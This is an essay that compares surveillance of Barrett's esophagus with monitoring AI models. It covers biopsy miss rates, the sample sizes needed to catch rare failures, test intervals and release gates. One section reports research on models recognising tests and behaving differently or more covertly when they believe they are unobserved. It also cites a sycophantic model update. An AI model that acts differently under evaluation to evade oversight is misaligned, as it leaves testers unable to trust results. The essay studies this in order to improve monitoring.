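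Curtius and colleagues built a simulation that starts with single cells, which mutate and multiply at rates fitted to American cancer statistics. It places the resulting clones as patches on a grid of tissue, then takes biopsies from each simulated patient following the Seattle protocol. Among simulated 60-year-old men, the biopsies found high-grade dysplasia in 2.1% to 8.7%, depending on how much of a biopsy had to be abnormal for the pathologist to notice. The shape of the patches made little difference.

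Even when doctors followed the protocol perfectly, the biopsies missed the dysplasia in most of the simulated patients who had it. Among the men whose biopsies found high-grade dysplasia, 3% to 14% also had a cancer that the biopsies missed. But the simulation counts every surviving clone of premalignant cells, no matter how small, as high-grade dysplasia, so it may overstate how much important disease doctors miss.

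### Skipped biopsies and missed cancers

Many endoscopists do not follow the protocol. A 12-centimetre segment requires roughly 24 to 48 biopsies, and *Winning the battle against Barrett esophagus and esophageal adenocarcinoma* cites a study in which adherence fell from 80% for segments of up to four centimetres to 38% for those longer than eight. So the patients with the most tissue at risk were the least likely to get all the required biopsies.

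Time is probably part of the reason. In the trial that Vithayathil and colleagues analysed, a full examination took a median of 16.5 minutes, and each extra centimetre of Barrett's tissue added almost a minute. The endoscopists worked at two specialist centres and took about four biopsies per two centimetres even in the longest segments, so people with the time and training can follow the protocol.

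The same Cleveland Clinic article reports a meta-analysis of 24 studies and 820 cancers. Doctors diagnosed 25% of the cancers within a year of the endoscopy that first found Barrett's esophagus, and most of these were probably already present at that endoscopy. *Post-endoscopy esophageal adenocarcinoma and root cause analysis in Auckland, New Zealand* (Shin, Kang and Walmsley, 2025) reports that 45 (7.1%) of the region's 633 esophageal adenocarcinomas were diagnosed between 6 and 36 months after an endoscopy that had failed to detect them. This much lower figure is compatible with the first because the Auckland total includes people who had never had an endoscopy before their diagnosis, and its count of missed cancers excludes those found in the first six months.

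In *Characteristics and causes of post-endoscopy Barrett's neoplasia*, Kako, Iwaya and colleagues (2026) studied why endoscopists miss these lesions. They collected 31 cases of high-grade dysplasia or early cancer from six Japanese hospitals and reviewed photographs from an endoscopy 7 to 36 months earlier. In 22 cases (71%), the lesion was visible in the photographs but the endoscopist had not recognised it, often mistaking it for inflammation. In the other nine, nobody had photographed that part of the esophagus. Those nine included six of the ten misses in long segments of Barrett's esophagus but only three of the 21 in short ones.

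The reviewers knew where each lesion had later appeared, which must have made it easier to spot. Japanese endoscopists do not routinely take random biopsies, so the study does not show how many of the 31 lesions the Seattle protocol would have caught.

AI tests can fail in both of these ways. OpenAI had no sycophancy test before its GPT-4o update, which was like leaving part of the esophagus unphotographed. A grader can also fail to detect a bad answer it is given. In Kaplan's experiment on harmful medical advice, the AI grader labelled only 77% of the known harmful answers as harmful.

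### Random and targeted biopsies

If endoscopists overlook visible lesions, better training should help. *Dedicated Endoscopy for Barrett's Oesophagus With Higher Dysplasia Yield* (Gamakaranage, Britton and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising surveillance at six British hospitals. Endoscopists with special training or expert supervision regularly examined Barrett's patients on dedicated lists, while endoscopists without that training saw these patients among many others on ordinary lists.

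| | Dedicated lists | Ordinary lists |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 1,037 | 976 |
| Endoscopists | 15 | 167 |
| Narrow-band imaging (coloured light that brings out surface patterns) | 90.7% | 33.3% |
| Acetic acid spray (dysplastic areas lose their whiteness early) | 65.1% | 4.5% |
| Visible lesion described | 21.9% | 6.3% |
| Seattle protocol followed | 92.6% | 76.6% |
| Dysplasia or cancer found | 6.9% | 2.8% |

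The dedicated lists found one more patient with dysplasia or cancer for every 24 procedures. The hospitals did not assign patients at random, so some of the difference may reflect which patients went to which list, although average age and segment length were similar. The researchers also did not measure whether fewer patients on the dedicated lists later turned out to have a missed cancer.

Dedicated endoscopists followed the Seattle protocol for random biopsies more often and found more dysplasia. Yet across all 2,013 procedures, the odds of finding dysplasia were about half as high when the endoscopist had followed the protocol (odds ratio 0.47). Moral-Villarejo and Ortiz-Fernandez-Sordo suggest that skilled endoscopists skip the random biopsies once they have seen a lesion to target. This could explain the overall pattern, but skipping cannot have been common on the dedicated lists, where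 adherence was 92.6%.

The odds ratio also doesn't show that random biopsies are useless. The same analysis linked recording the inspection time to lower odds of finding dysplasia (odds ratio 0.49), though recording the time is unlikely to make dysplasia harder to find. The analysis examined each factor separately, so other differences between the procedures could have produced both results.

Vithayathil and colleagues offer a more direct comparison, because each of their 142 patients had both kinds of biopsy in one procedure. None of the patients had an obvious lesion. The endoscopist first took targeted biopsies of anything slightly suspicious, then random ones following the Seattle protocol. Together, the two methods found 30 patients with dysplasia or very early cancer. Random biopsies found 26 of them and targeted biopsies found 18, with 14 found by both.

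Without the random biopsies, doctors would have missed 12 of the 30 patients. Targeted and random biopsies each found 11 of the 15 patients with high-grade dysplasia or early cancer. Targeted biopsies found one affected patient for every 10 taken, compared with one for every 61 random biopsies.

The endoscopists in this comparison could not use narrow-band imaging or acetic acid, which might have helped them target their biopsies. But Peleg, Ollech and colleagues used advanced imaging alongside the protocol in every procedure and still found that the protocol detected more dysplasia (*Seattle Protocol Is More Effective in Detection of Dysplasia*, 2023). On this evidence, random biopsies remain worthwhile even after a skilled endoscopist has looked carefully.

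The overlap between the methods also gives a rough estimate of how many patients both missed. Targeted biopsies caught 18 patients, including 14 of the 26 that random biopsies caught, or 54%. If those 18 were also 54% of all affected patients, there were about 33 in total, three more than the two methods found. AI testers could make the same kind of estimate by running two different kinds of test on one model. Their estimate would probably be too low, because failures that are hard to find by one method are often hard to find by another.

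### Rare failures in a large number of conversations

The formula for biopsies also applies to a random sample of conversations. If a chatbot fails seriously in one conversation out of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including a failure.

| Share affected | Chance of a hit in 16 samples | Chance of a hit in 1,000 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | Almost 100% | 59 |
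| 2% | 28% | Almost 100% | 149 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 10% | About 30,000 |

For rare failures, the number in the last column is roughly three divided by the failure rate. By the same rule, a tester who finds no failures in 1,000 random conversations can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three in 1,000. That still allows almost 3,000 failures a day on a service with a million daily conversations.

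The number of conversations a service handles hardly affects how many a tester needs to sample. A random sample of 30,000 estimates the failure rate about as precisely for 100 million conversations as for one million. But the sample has to be random, and most AI tests use questions written for the test. Results from 30,000 such questions may be a poor guide to the failure rate in real use.

Failures also tend to cluster. Suppose 90% of the chatbot's failures occur in the 1% of conversations that concern medication. The failure rate in those conversations is then 0.9%, and a tester who samples only them needs about 330 to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, compared with 30,000 from the whole service. Like a targeted biopsy, this sampling misses problems elsewhere, in this case the other 10% of failures. The 0.9% rate also does not apply to the whole service.

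Clustering can make a sample less informative than its size suggests. If a tester asks one question in six wordings, the six answers will resemble each other and provide less information than answers to six separate questions. In Kaplan's experiment, this similarity multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. In the worst case, 30,000 such answers would be about as informative as 10,000 independent ones.

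### Forecasting failures that a test did not find

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate rare failures from a smaller sample. Testers usually record only whether each reply was good or bad. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability, *p*, that a given query will produce a bad reply, either by sending the query many times or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. A query that has produced only good replies may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a bad one.

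The highest *p* in the sample rises fairly regularly as the number of queries grows. Each time the number of queries rises tenfold, −log *p* for the riskiest query tends to shrink by a constant factor. The researchers estimate that factor from the ten riskiest queries in the test and use it to predict the highest *p* among a much larger number of queries.

For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If *p* is the chance of a bad reply, −log₁₀ *p* has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest in 100,000. The riskiest query in 100,000 would then produce a bad reply about once in 60 attempts, although the developer may not have seen a single bad reply in the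 test.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make the model look safer than it is.

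The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all now old models. The method also assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. If users start asking about different things after release, the forecast may be badly wrong, and the developer would need a new sample of queries to correct it.

### How small a change a test can detect

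Surveillance also involves comparing each examination with the last, so the examiner must know how much two results can differ by chance. Kaplan measured this with a null test, in which each version of a model answered every question twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero. Across 40 comparisons on the self-interest questions, the measured difference was typically about three percentage points. Two of the 40 appeared statistically significant, the number expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

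From this variation, Kaplan calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. With the 30 self-interest questions, it ranged from about 3 to 11 points. The test was most precise for Qwen with reasoning on, because that model gave a good answer about 95% of the time and its answers varied little. With a set of 35 harmful requests, each in only one wording, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points.

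A tester needs four times as many questions to halve the smallest drift they can detect. Kaplan estimated that detecting a five-point change in the more variable models would take 50 to 140 questions.

When the AI grader scored the same 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. It accounted for only 2–16% of the variation in the comparisons, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness, so a better grader would have helped less than reducing that randomness. In Barrett's esophagus, by contrast, disagreement between pathologists is a large part of the problem. The AI grader can be consistent and still be wrong, but if it makes the same mistakes before and after an update, they should largely cancel out in the comparison.

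Small changes in rare behaviour require much larger samples. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 0.4% of the time before an update and 0.9% afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a tester needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.009 × 0.991) / (0.009 − 0.004)² ≈ 4,000

The tester would expect about 16 misaligned replies from the old version and 36 from the new one. If the replies came from groups of similar questions, the number needed could rise to 12,000. Kaplan points out that a well-known test of emergent misalignment has only eight questions, so thousands of replies to it still amount to eight independent cases.

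A finding of "no change" therefore means little unless the tester also reports how large a change the test could have missed. Even then, the result applies only to the settings tested. For the copy trained on 75% harmful advice, Kaplan could rule out a drift of more than three points in either direction, but only with reasoning on.

### When a model recognises the test

Many models can tell tests from real use when asked. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were tests. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89 on the c-statistic, the measure used earlier for the Barrett's risk scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

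This shows that models can recognise tests, but not that they do so when nobody asks. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of models' internal activations that come closer to showing whether they do. The activations showed signs that the model recognised a test in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding tasks, in 16% of a test of destructive coding, and in under 1% of real Claude conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

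The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations to make it less likely to say it was being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests that gave it the chance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites similar work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that such changes affected safety-related behaviour in different directions depending on the model. It also cites a study in which Schoen and colleagues edited remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning, which changed how often the model acted covertly.

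However, Knecht and colleagues added or removed such remarks in open models' reasoning and found at most small effects on the models' answers. Kaplan's results also give some reassurance. Two AI judges rated the questions as very test-like, averaging about 6 out of 7, but the most test-like self-interest questions showed no more drift than the others. Qwen mentioned being tested most often, on 75% of questions, when the conversation included harmful medical exchanges, and its answers barely changed in that run.

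The results may disagree partly because the researchers altered different things. Removing a remark from a model's reasoning does not necessarily remove the recognition behind it, so editing the text could have a small effect even if changing the activations has a larger one. The models and behaviours also differed, and Kaplan did not test a model that deliberately hides its behaviour from testers.

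Testers also cannot rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. Li and colleagues cite work in which models without a reasoning phase mentioned this less than 1% of the time, although their behaviour did not clearly suggest that they were unaware. When a model mentions it often, the test may become hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a frontier model for this reason.

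A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly reduce the chance of finding a problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of 1,000 real conversations but only one of 100,000 when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of the test questions. The tester will then see misbehaviour in about one of 9,000 replies. A test with 3,000 questions would have about a 28% chance of finding the problem, instead of the 95% chance it would have if the model misbehaved as often as it does in real conversations. Repeating the test would not reveal the mistake, because the second result would have the same bias.

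Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a test because it concludes that its actions will have no real consequences. A tester who doesn't know the direction of the bias cannot simply adjust the score.

### Sampling real conversations

The most direct way around this problem is to examine the model's behaviour in real use. If models show signs of recognising a test in fewer than 1% of real conversations, a random sample of those conversations should be largely free of the bias. It would also include the mix of topics and users that Rao and colleagues say controlled tests lack. But any failure in the sample has already reached a user.

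A developer can make tests more realistic before release by taking a real conversation, deleting the last reply and asking the new model to write another. But Li and colleagues found that the earlier replies still carry traces of the model that wrote them. Conversations written by GPT and Gemini models seemed more like tests than those written by Claude models, even after the researchers replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models as the one being tested.

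The method is harder to apply to agents. A new model cannot safely resend a real customer's emails or repeat a purchase, so the tester has to simulate the email account or the shop, and the model may recognise the simulation.

Sampling real conversations also reduces users' privacy. If failures occur once in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 30,000 will contain about three. An automated grader could screen them all first, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of the good ones, staff would have to read about 300 harmless conversations to confirm those three failures. Some would be about illness, relationships or money. Removing names would help, but a person's circumstances can still identify them.

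Access also limits sampling. A company that runs a chatbot can sample its own traffic, but an outside researcher usually has to rely on conversations that users have chosen to share.

Asking for permission protects users better but can distort the sample. Suppose 10% of users agree to share their conversations, but only 2% of people in a mental health crisis do. Conversations about a crisis would then appear in the sample at a fifth of their true frequency. If all the serious failures occurred in those conversations, a true rate of one in 10,000 would look like one in 50,000. The company would then need about 150,000 shared conversations, instead of 30,000, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

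## How often to examine, and when to examine at once

Periodic surveillance, however thorough, works well only if a problem's detectable phase is usually longer than the gap between examinations. In many cases of Barrett's esophagus, that phase probably lasts years. For a faulty AI update it may last a few days, so the company would do better to test the system when it makes the change than to wait for the next scheduled test.

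### How doctors set the interval

European, American and British guidelines give similar intervals for patients without dysplasia. *Diagnosis and management of Barrett esophagus*, from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE), bases them on the length of the Barrett's segment. Wani and colleagues set intervals in much the same way for American patients, provided that the last examination was of high quality. The British *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) guidance on monitoring* gives ranges so that doctors can also consider age, sex, smoking and family history.

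| Length of Barrett's segment | Europe | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm to under 3 cm | 5 years | Up to 5 years | 3–5 years |
| 3 cm to under 10 cm | 3 years | 3 years | 2–3 years |
| 10 cm or more | Referral to an expert centre | 3 years | 2–3 years |

ESGE calls its surveillance intervals a weak recommendation based on low-quality evidence. The British committee found no evidence for an optimal frequency and followed existing practice. In *A genomic biomarker-based model for cancer risk stratification of non-dysplastic Barrett's esophagus*, Hoefnagel, Mostafavi and colleagues (2020) warn that lengthening the Dutch interval from three years to five, as proposed, could let more cancers reach an advanced stage between visits.

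Intervals also depend on the findings. ESGE advises another endoscopy after six months if an expert pathologist confirms low-grade dysplasia or an indefinite result. After successful treatment of high-grade dysplasia or early cancer, it recommends examinations at one, two, three, four, five, seven and ten years, after which the patient may stop. In *Winning the battle against Barrett esophagus and esophageal adenocarcinoma*, Katzka similarly suggests examining newly diagnosed patients more often in the early years. Because doctors miss so many cancers at the first endoscopy, he would repeat it within a year, and he doubts that surveillance beyond six years is the best use of resources.

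ESGE says doctors can consider stopping surveillance if the patient was at least 75 at the latest endoscopy or is likely to live less than five years. The 62-year-old man with the five-centimetre segment would reach that point with his visit at 77. American advice is less tied to one age. GI & Hepatology News' *AGA update sets limits on endoscopic surveillance in older adults* describes a cost-effectiveness analysis in which the best stopping age ranged from 69, for women with severe other illnesses, to 81, for men with none. Patients who could not undergo treatment should stop at any age, because a finding would not help them.

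Segment length predicts how likely a cancer is better than it predicts how fast the cancer will grow. A long segment justifies more frequent visits mainly because each visit is more likely to find something. Whether a visit comes in time depends on how fast the disease progresses, which is much harder to measure.

### Modelling how fast a cancer grows

Doctors treat high-grade dysplasia when they find it, so researchers have to model its progression to cancer mathematically instead of observing it. Curtius and colleagues tested the Seattle protocol in simulation, using a multistage clonal expansion model that they built because doctors lacked evidence-based tools for planning surveillance.

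In the model, normal lining turns into Barrett's tissue at a random age. Cells in that tissue then mutate at random, and a cell with the necessary mutations can start a premalignant clone, a group of cells descended from it. Each cell in the clone divides at rate α and dies at rate β. The clone's expected size after *t* years is e^((α − β)*t*), but its actual size depends heavily on chance while it is small. A further mutation in any of its cells can start a malignant clone, which grows in the same way at its own rate.

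For example, suppose premalignant cells divide 10 times a year and die at a rate of 9.9 a year (illustrative values). Of 1,000 cells that each start a clone, only about 12 would have living descendants after 20 years, and the other clones would have died out undetected. The surviving clones would average about 640 cells each.

The growth rate also determines how long the detectable phase lasts. If biopsies can find a clone at *N*₁ cells and it causes harm at *N*₂ cells, a steadily growing clone takes about ln(*N*₂/*N*₁)/(α − β) years to grow from *N*₁ to *N*₂, where α − β is the net growth rate. A thousandfold increase takes about 6.9 years at a net growth rate of 1 a year, but only about eight months at 10 a year.

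To choose an interval, researchers can examine the same simulated patients every two, three or five years and count the cancers each schedule finds in time and the endoscopies it requires. But they must infer the growth rates, largely from national cancer statistics, and this is a weakness because slow growth from many clones and fast growth from a few may produce similar numbers of cancers but require different schedules.

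Direct measurements suggest that most Barrett's tissue changes slowly. In *Dynamic clonal equilibrium and predetermined cancer risk in Barrett's oesophagus*, researchers brushed cells from 195 patients without dysplasia at two visits about three years apart, and from 90 of them at a third visit, then used fluorescent markers to detect genetic changes in single cells. They saw a clone expand only once every 36.8 patient-years, or in roughly one patient in 12 over three years. Genetic diversity stayed fairly stable, and its level at the first visit predicted who would progress.

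The researchers concluded that the risk of cancer is largely set from the start. If so, one good measurement might be worth more than several routine visits. In *A personalized and dynamic risk estimation model*, Roumans, Spaander and colleagues (2022) argue instead that a single result may be unreliable, and they study how dysplasia and two protein markers, p53 and SOX2, change over successive visits. Both ideas can be true if the underlying risk is stable but each measurement of it is noisy. Neither study shows how long the detectable phase lasts in the few patients who do get cancer.

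### The share of cases caught in time

The formula given at the start, *d*/*T*, assumes that every detectable phase has the same length and that the test never misses. A more realistic version lets the length vary. If it follows an exponential distribution with mean *m*, the chance that a phase lasts longer than *u* is e^(−*u*/*m*). Many phases are then shorter than the mean, and a few are much longer.

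If the problem begins at a random time, the wait until the next examination is equally likely to be anything from zero to *T*. Averaging e^(−*u*/*m*) over those waits gives the chance that the problem is still in its detectable phase at the next examination:

*A* = (*m*/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/*m*))

The test then finds it with probability *s*, the test's sensitivity. If the test misses it, which has probability 1 − *s*, the problem must remain harmless for another full interval before the next chance, which has probability e^(−*T*/*m*). Each further visit therefore multiplies the chance of detection by the same factor, (1 − *s*)e^(−*T*/*m*). Adding up the visits gives the total share caught before harm:

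*D* = *sA* / (1 − (1 − *s*)e^(−*T*/*m*))

The table below uses a sensitivity of 80%. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Mean detectable phase | Visit every year | Every 2 years | Every 3 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 87% | 76% | 68% | 55% |
| 1 year | 55% | 36% | 26% | 16% |
| 3 months | 20% | 10% | 7% | 4% |

If the phase lasts five years, visits every three years catch about two-thirds of cases. If it lasts three months, they catch 7%, and even yearly visits would miss four out of five.

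The formula also helps to explain why guidelines use segment length. Suppose the detectable phase averages five years for everyone, and the annual cancer rates are those cited by Wani and colleagues, 0.06% for short segments and 0.31% for longer ones. Moving 1,000 patients from three-yearly to five-yearly visits avoids about 1,300 endoscopies over ten years. This leads to one extra late cancer for every 1,700 endoscopies avoided among patients with short segments, and one for every 330 among those with longer segments. The share of cancers caught falls by the same amount in both groups, but patients with longer segments develop more cancers.

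Suppose a fault in an AI system causes harm after three days on average, and the company reviews the system every 90 days with a test of the same sensitivity. The review catches about 3% of such faults in time.

| When the company tests | Share of faults caught before harm |
|---|---|
| Every 90 days | 3% |
| Every 30 days | 8% |
| Every week | 32% |
| Every day | 79% |
| Once, at the update that causes the fault | 80% |

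Testing once at each update works as well as testing daily, because the test happens before a fault in the update can reach anyone. It also requires far fewer tests, unless the company updates the system almost every day.

These figures are probably too optimistic, because the formula assumes that a missed problem has another 80% chance of being detected next time. The test may never be able to find some problems. An endoscopist may overlook the same awkward fold at every visit, and a set of questions that does not cover flattery will miss it every day. If the test always finds 80% of problems and never finds the other 20%, three-yearly visits with a five-year phase catch 60% instead of 68%, and daily AI tests catch 68% instead of 79%. Using different questions each time or a different kind of test would help.

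### Why examinations find the slow cases

A slow cancer can be present at several visits before it causes symptoms, while a fast one may begin and cause symptoms between two visits. Suppose 100 patients have cancers with a five-year detectable phase and another 100 have cancers with a three-month phase. Visits every three years would catch about 68 of the slow cancers and 7 of the fast ones. Slow cancers would make up half of all the cancers but 91% of those caught at visits.

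When doctors find a cancer at a scheduled visit, the patient will tend to live longer than other patients, even if treatment does nothing, because cancers found this way tend to grow more slowly. Statisticians call this length bias. Lead-time bias adds to the apparent benefit of scheduled visits, because survival is counted from an earlier diagnosis.

Both biases make real data hard to interpret. Zamani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated epidemiological and molecular data inform the relationship between precancer and cancer*, studied 3,100 British patients with esophageal adenocarcinoma. Of those who had been under surveillance, 56% had a tumour at the earliest invasive stage, compared with 19% of all the patients. The researchers take this as a sign that surveillance has some benefit. It may be, but surveillance would also have selected for slower-growing tumours, and some patients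 whose cancers grew fastest between visits may have been too ill to join the study.

An AI company that relied on quarterly reviews could make the same mistake. Its records would contain mostly faults that develop slowly, so its staff might decide that slow drift was the main danger. They would also need to count the faults that users found.

### Sudden changes in Barrett's esophagus

Barrett's tissue can also change abruptly at the genetic level. *Genomic catastrophes frequently arise in esophageal adenocarcinoma and drive tumorigenesis* (Nones, Waddell and colleagues, 2014) focuses on chromothripsis, in which a chromosome shatters and the cell joins the pieces back together in the wrong order. The researchers sequenced the whole genomes of 22 cancers and found signs of shattering in eight. They then screened another 101 with a cheaper method and found signs in 32. In total, 40 of the 123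 cancers (33%) showed signs of shattering, compared with 5% in an earlier survey across ten types of cancer.

When a chromosome shatters, a few cell divisions can produce changes that would otherwise take many separate mutations. In one tumour, six fragments of chromosome 8 had joined into a small extra chromosome carrying *MYC*, a gene that drives cell growth, and the tumour had made many copies of this small chromosome. Six of the 22 sequenced cancers showed another kind of damage, in which chromosomes that have lost their protective tips fuse together and tear apart each time the cell divides. Genome doubling, in which a cell ends up with twice its usual number of chromosomes, is even more common. Zamani and colleagues found it in roughly three-quarters of the cancers they sequenced.

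Nones and colleagues suggested that these events could plausibly explain cancers that appear quickly in patients under careful surveillance. They could not show this directly, because they studied tumours after removal and could not tell when the damage had happened. The best evidence they cite on timing comes from Li and colleagues, who followed patients over time and found that chromosomal changes increased within the four years before a cancer diagnosis.

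If the changes were visible for the full four years, a patient examined every three years would always have at least one visit in that time, and a patient examined every five years would have one 80% of the time. But pathologists look for dysplasia and do not routinely look for broken chromosomes, so they may have less than four years in which to recognise a problem.

Sudden damage can also come well before the cancer. *Complex structural rearrangements are present in high-grade dysplastic Barrett's oesophagus samples* (Newell, Patel and colleagues, 2019) reports such damage in tissue that was not yet cancerous. A review, *Genomic and Transcriptomic Characteristics of Esophageal Adenocarcinoma*, cites work by Murugaesu and colleagues that places chromosome shattering early in the disease. If a chromosome shatters in one afternoon but the resulting clone takes five years to become dangerous,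 surveillance still has time to find it. The schedule should therefore depend on how fast the clone grows after the event.

### The dispute over a rapid pathway

The strongest challenge to periodic surveillance is the proposal by Sawas and colleagues that about 54% of these cancers follow a rapid pathway. According to Katzka's summary, patients on the slow pathway tend to have severe obesity and metabolic syndrome (a cluster of problems such as high blood pressure and high blood sugar). Those on the rapid pathway tend to be only mildly obese, and they survive for less time.

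If this is right, surveillance catches far fewer cancers in time than its schedule suggests. Suppose the slow 46% of cancers have a detectable phase of five years on average and the rapid 54% have one of three months. Visits every three years would catch only about 35% of all cancers in time, even if every patient were under surveillance.

Many patients have no visible Barrett's tissue when doctors find their cancer, which is part of the case for a second pathway. In studies reviewed in *Professionals’ views on the justification for esophageal adenocarcinoma screening*, the proportion of patients without this tissue ranged from 0% to 77%. Some researchers think these cancers arose without Barrett's esophagus, while others think the tumour grew over and destroyed the Barrett's tissue it came from.

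Zamani and colleagues looked for a separate pathway and concluded that one was unlikely. Of the 2,115 patients they could classify, 1,235 had signs of Barrett's tissue and 880 did not. They compared the genomes of 252 cancers from the first group with 183 from the second. Genome doubling occurred in 72% of the cancers with Barrett's tissue and 76% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Chromosome shattering and similar catastrophes were about equally common in both groups, although the researchers had expected them to speed up the cancers without Barrett's tissue.

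The only clear difference was the stage of the cancer, which supports the idea of overgrowth. Among the patients the researchers could classify, 77% of those with stage I cancer had visible Barrett's tissue, compared with 52% of those with stage III. Of the 166 classifiable patients who were diagnosed with Barrett's esophagus before their cancer, 21 had no visible Barrett's tissue left when the cancer was diagnosed. The researchers also tested eight cancers that had no visible Barrett's tissue around them for two proteins typical of that tissue, and four had at least one of the proteins.

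An earlier modelling study, *Computational modelling suggests that Barrett’s oesophagus may be the precursor of all* (Curtius, Rubenstein and colleagues, 2020), supports this. It concluded that Barrett's may account for every case of esophageal adenocarcinoma, so a second source is not needed to explain the observed number of cases.

This is good evidence against a pathway without Barrett's esophagus, but weaker evidence against rapid cancers. Zamani and colleagues compared tumours with and without visible Barrett's tissue and did not measure how fast each had grown. Cancers that follow the same pathway can still grow at different speeds. Nearly all their patients were also fit enough for curative treatment, so the study probably under-represents the most aggressive cancers. And if many cancers arise in very short segments of Barrett's tissue and then cover them, as the researchers suggest,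 most of those patients are not under surveillance, so a shorter interval would not help them.

The 54% figure is therefore doubtful as an estimate of how many cancers develop too fast to catch, but nobody has a reliable replacement. Sudden change is a problem for both Barrett's surveillance and AI monitoring. Doctors are at a further disadvantage because they can't tell when a chromosome has just shattered and have to examine patients on a schedule, whereas an AI company knows when it has deliberately changed its own system.

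### Review periods and triggers for AI systems

Current rules for AI already use both dates and events to decide when to examine a model. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to do a full assessment of serious risks before they put a model on the market, and to run lighter tests at "trigger points", which they can define by time, training compute, stage of development or a change in who has access.

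After release, the companies must update their report on a model if they have reason to think its safety case no longer holds, for example because further training or new tools have changed what it can do. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, including one for models that have not changed. They review their overall safety framework at least once a year. The six-month rule looks like a Barrett's interval, but the exception for unchanged models makes it depend partly on a trigger. That exception could also excuse a company from re-examining an unchanged model whose users have changed.

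AI companies' frameworks have mostly tied tests to gains in capability. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models for every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a fourfold increase, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers new or updated systems that could plausibly reach a new danger threshold. These triggers suit a model that is becoming more capable, but a change in a model's manner, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update, would probably set off none of them.

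Participants in the US standards institute's workshops did not agree on the right schedule. Rao and colleagues report that one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" They also cite the question of when to stop, which doctors have at least partly answered. One suggestion is to stop when a developer withdraws a model or releases a more powerful one.

It isn't safe to stop examining a model only because a better one has appeared or because its developer has withdrawn it. Many customers may stay on the old model, and it may still be available elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A sensible rule would be to continue examinations until nobody can use the model.

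### Tests that block a release

A release gate is a test triggered by an update, and an update that fails does not go into use until someone has reviewed it. Chishti and colleagues propose gates for businesses that build software on another company's model. The business writes down what the model must do, then groups its tests by the kind of damage a failure could cause. It compares each group's results with a separate threshold, so a good average cannot hide a serious failure in one area.

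In their example, an assistant writes code for a company's internal systems. More than 95% of its database code must pass the tests, all of its structured data must follow the required format, and none of its code may have a security flaw. If an update fails, the business can rewrite its prompts, change its workflow or switch to a backup model, and then test again.

Chishti and colleagues tried a small version of this with 25 prompts and seven Claude models. Database and login code stayed fairly stable across models, but tasks involving structured data often went wrong. One newer model wrapped its output in information the prompts had not requested. A person might barely notice that, but it could stop another program from reading the data. These results support separate thresholds, though the trial was too small to show how many faults a gate would catch in practice.

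Random variation makes any threshold unreliable for models whose true pass rate is close to it. A gate that requires at least 95 passes in 100 independent attempts would block a model with a true pass rate of 97% about 8% of the time, and let through one with a true rate of 93% about 29% of the time. More attempts would reduce both errors but cost more. Chishti and colleagues chose their own thresholds by intuition and say that setting them properly remains an open problem.

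A gate also works only if the business can refuse the update. A business that has fixed a dated snapshot can keep using it until the provider shuts it down. If its requests go to whichever model the provider currently prefers, the business learns of a change afterwards, if at all, and its checks can only detect problems once the new model is already in use.

### Three kinds of trigger

Rules that require action after a "material" or "substantial" change let companies decide which changes count. Abraham and Bucknall, who scored companies on disclosure, propose replacing these words with three measurable triggers.

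| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Carry out a full new evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move beyond a set threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, search, tools, routing or similar parts | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

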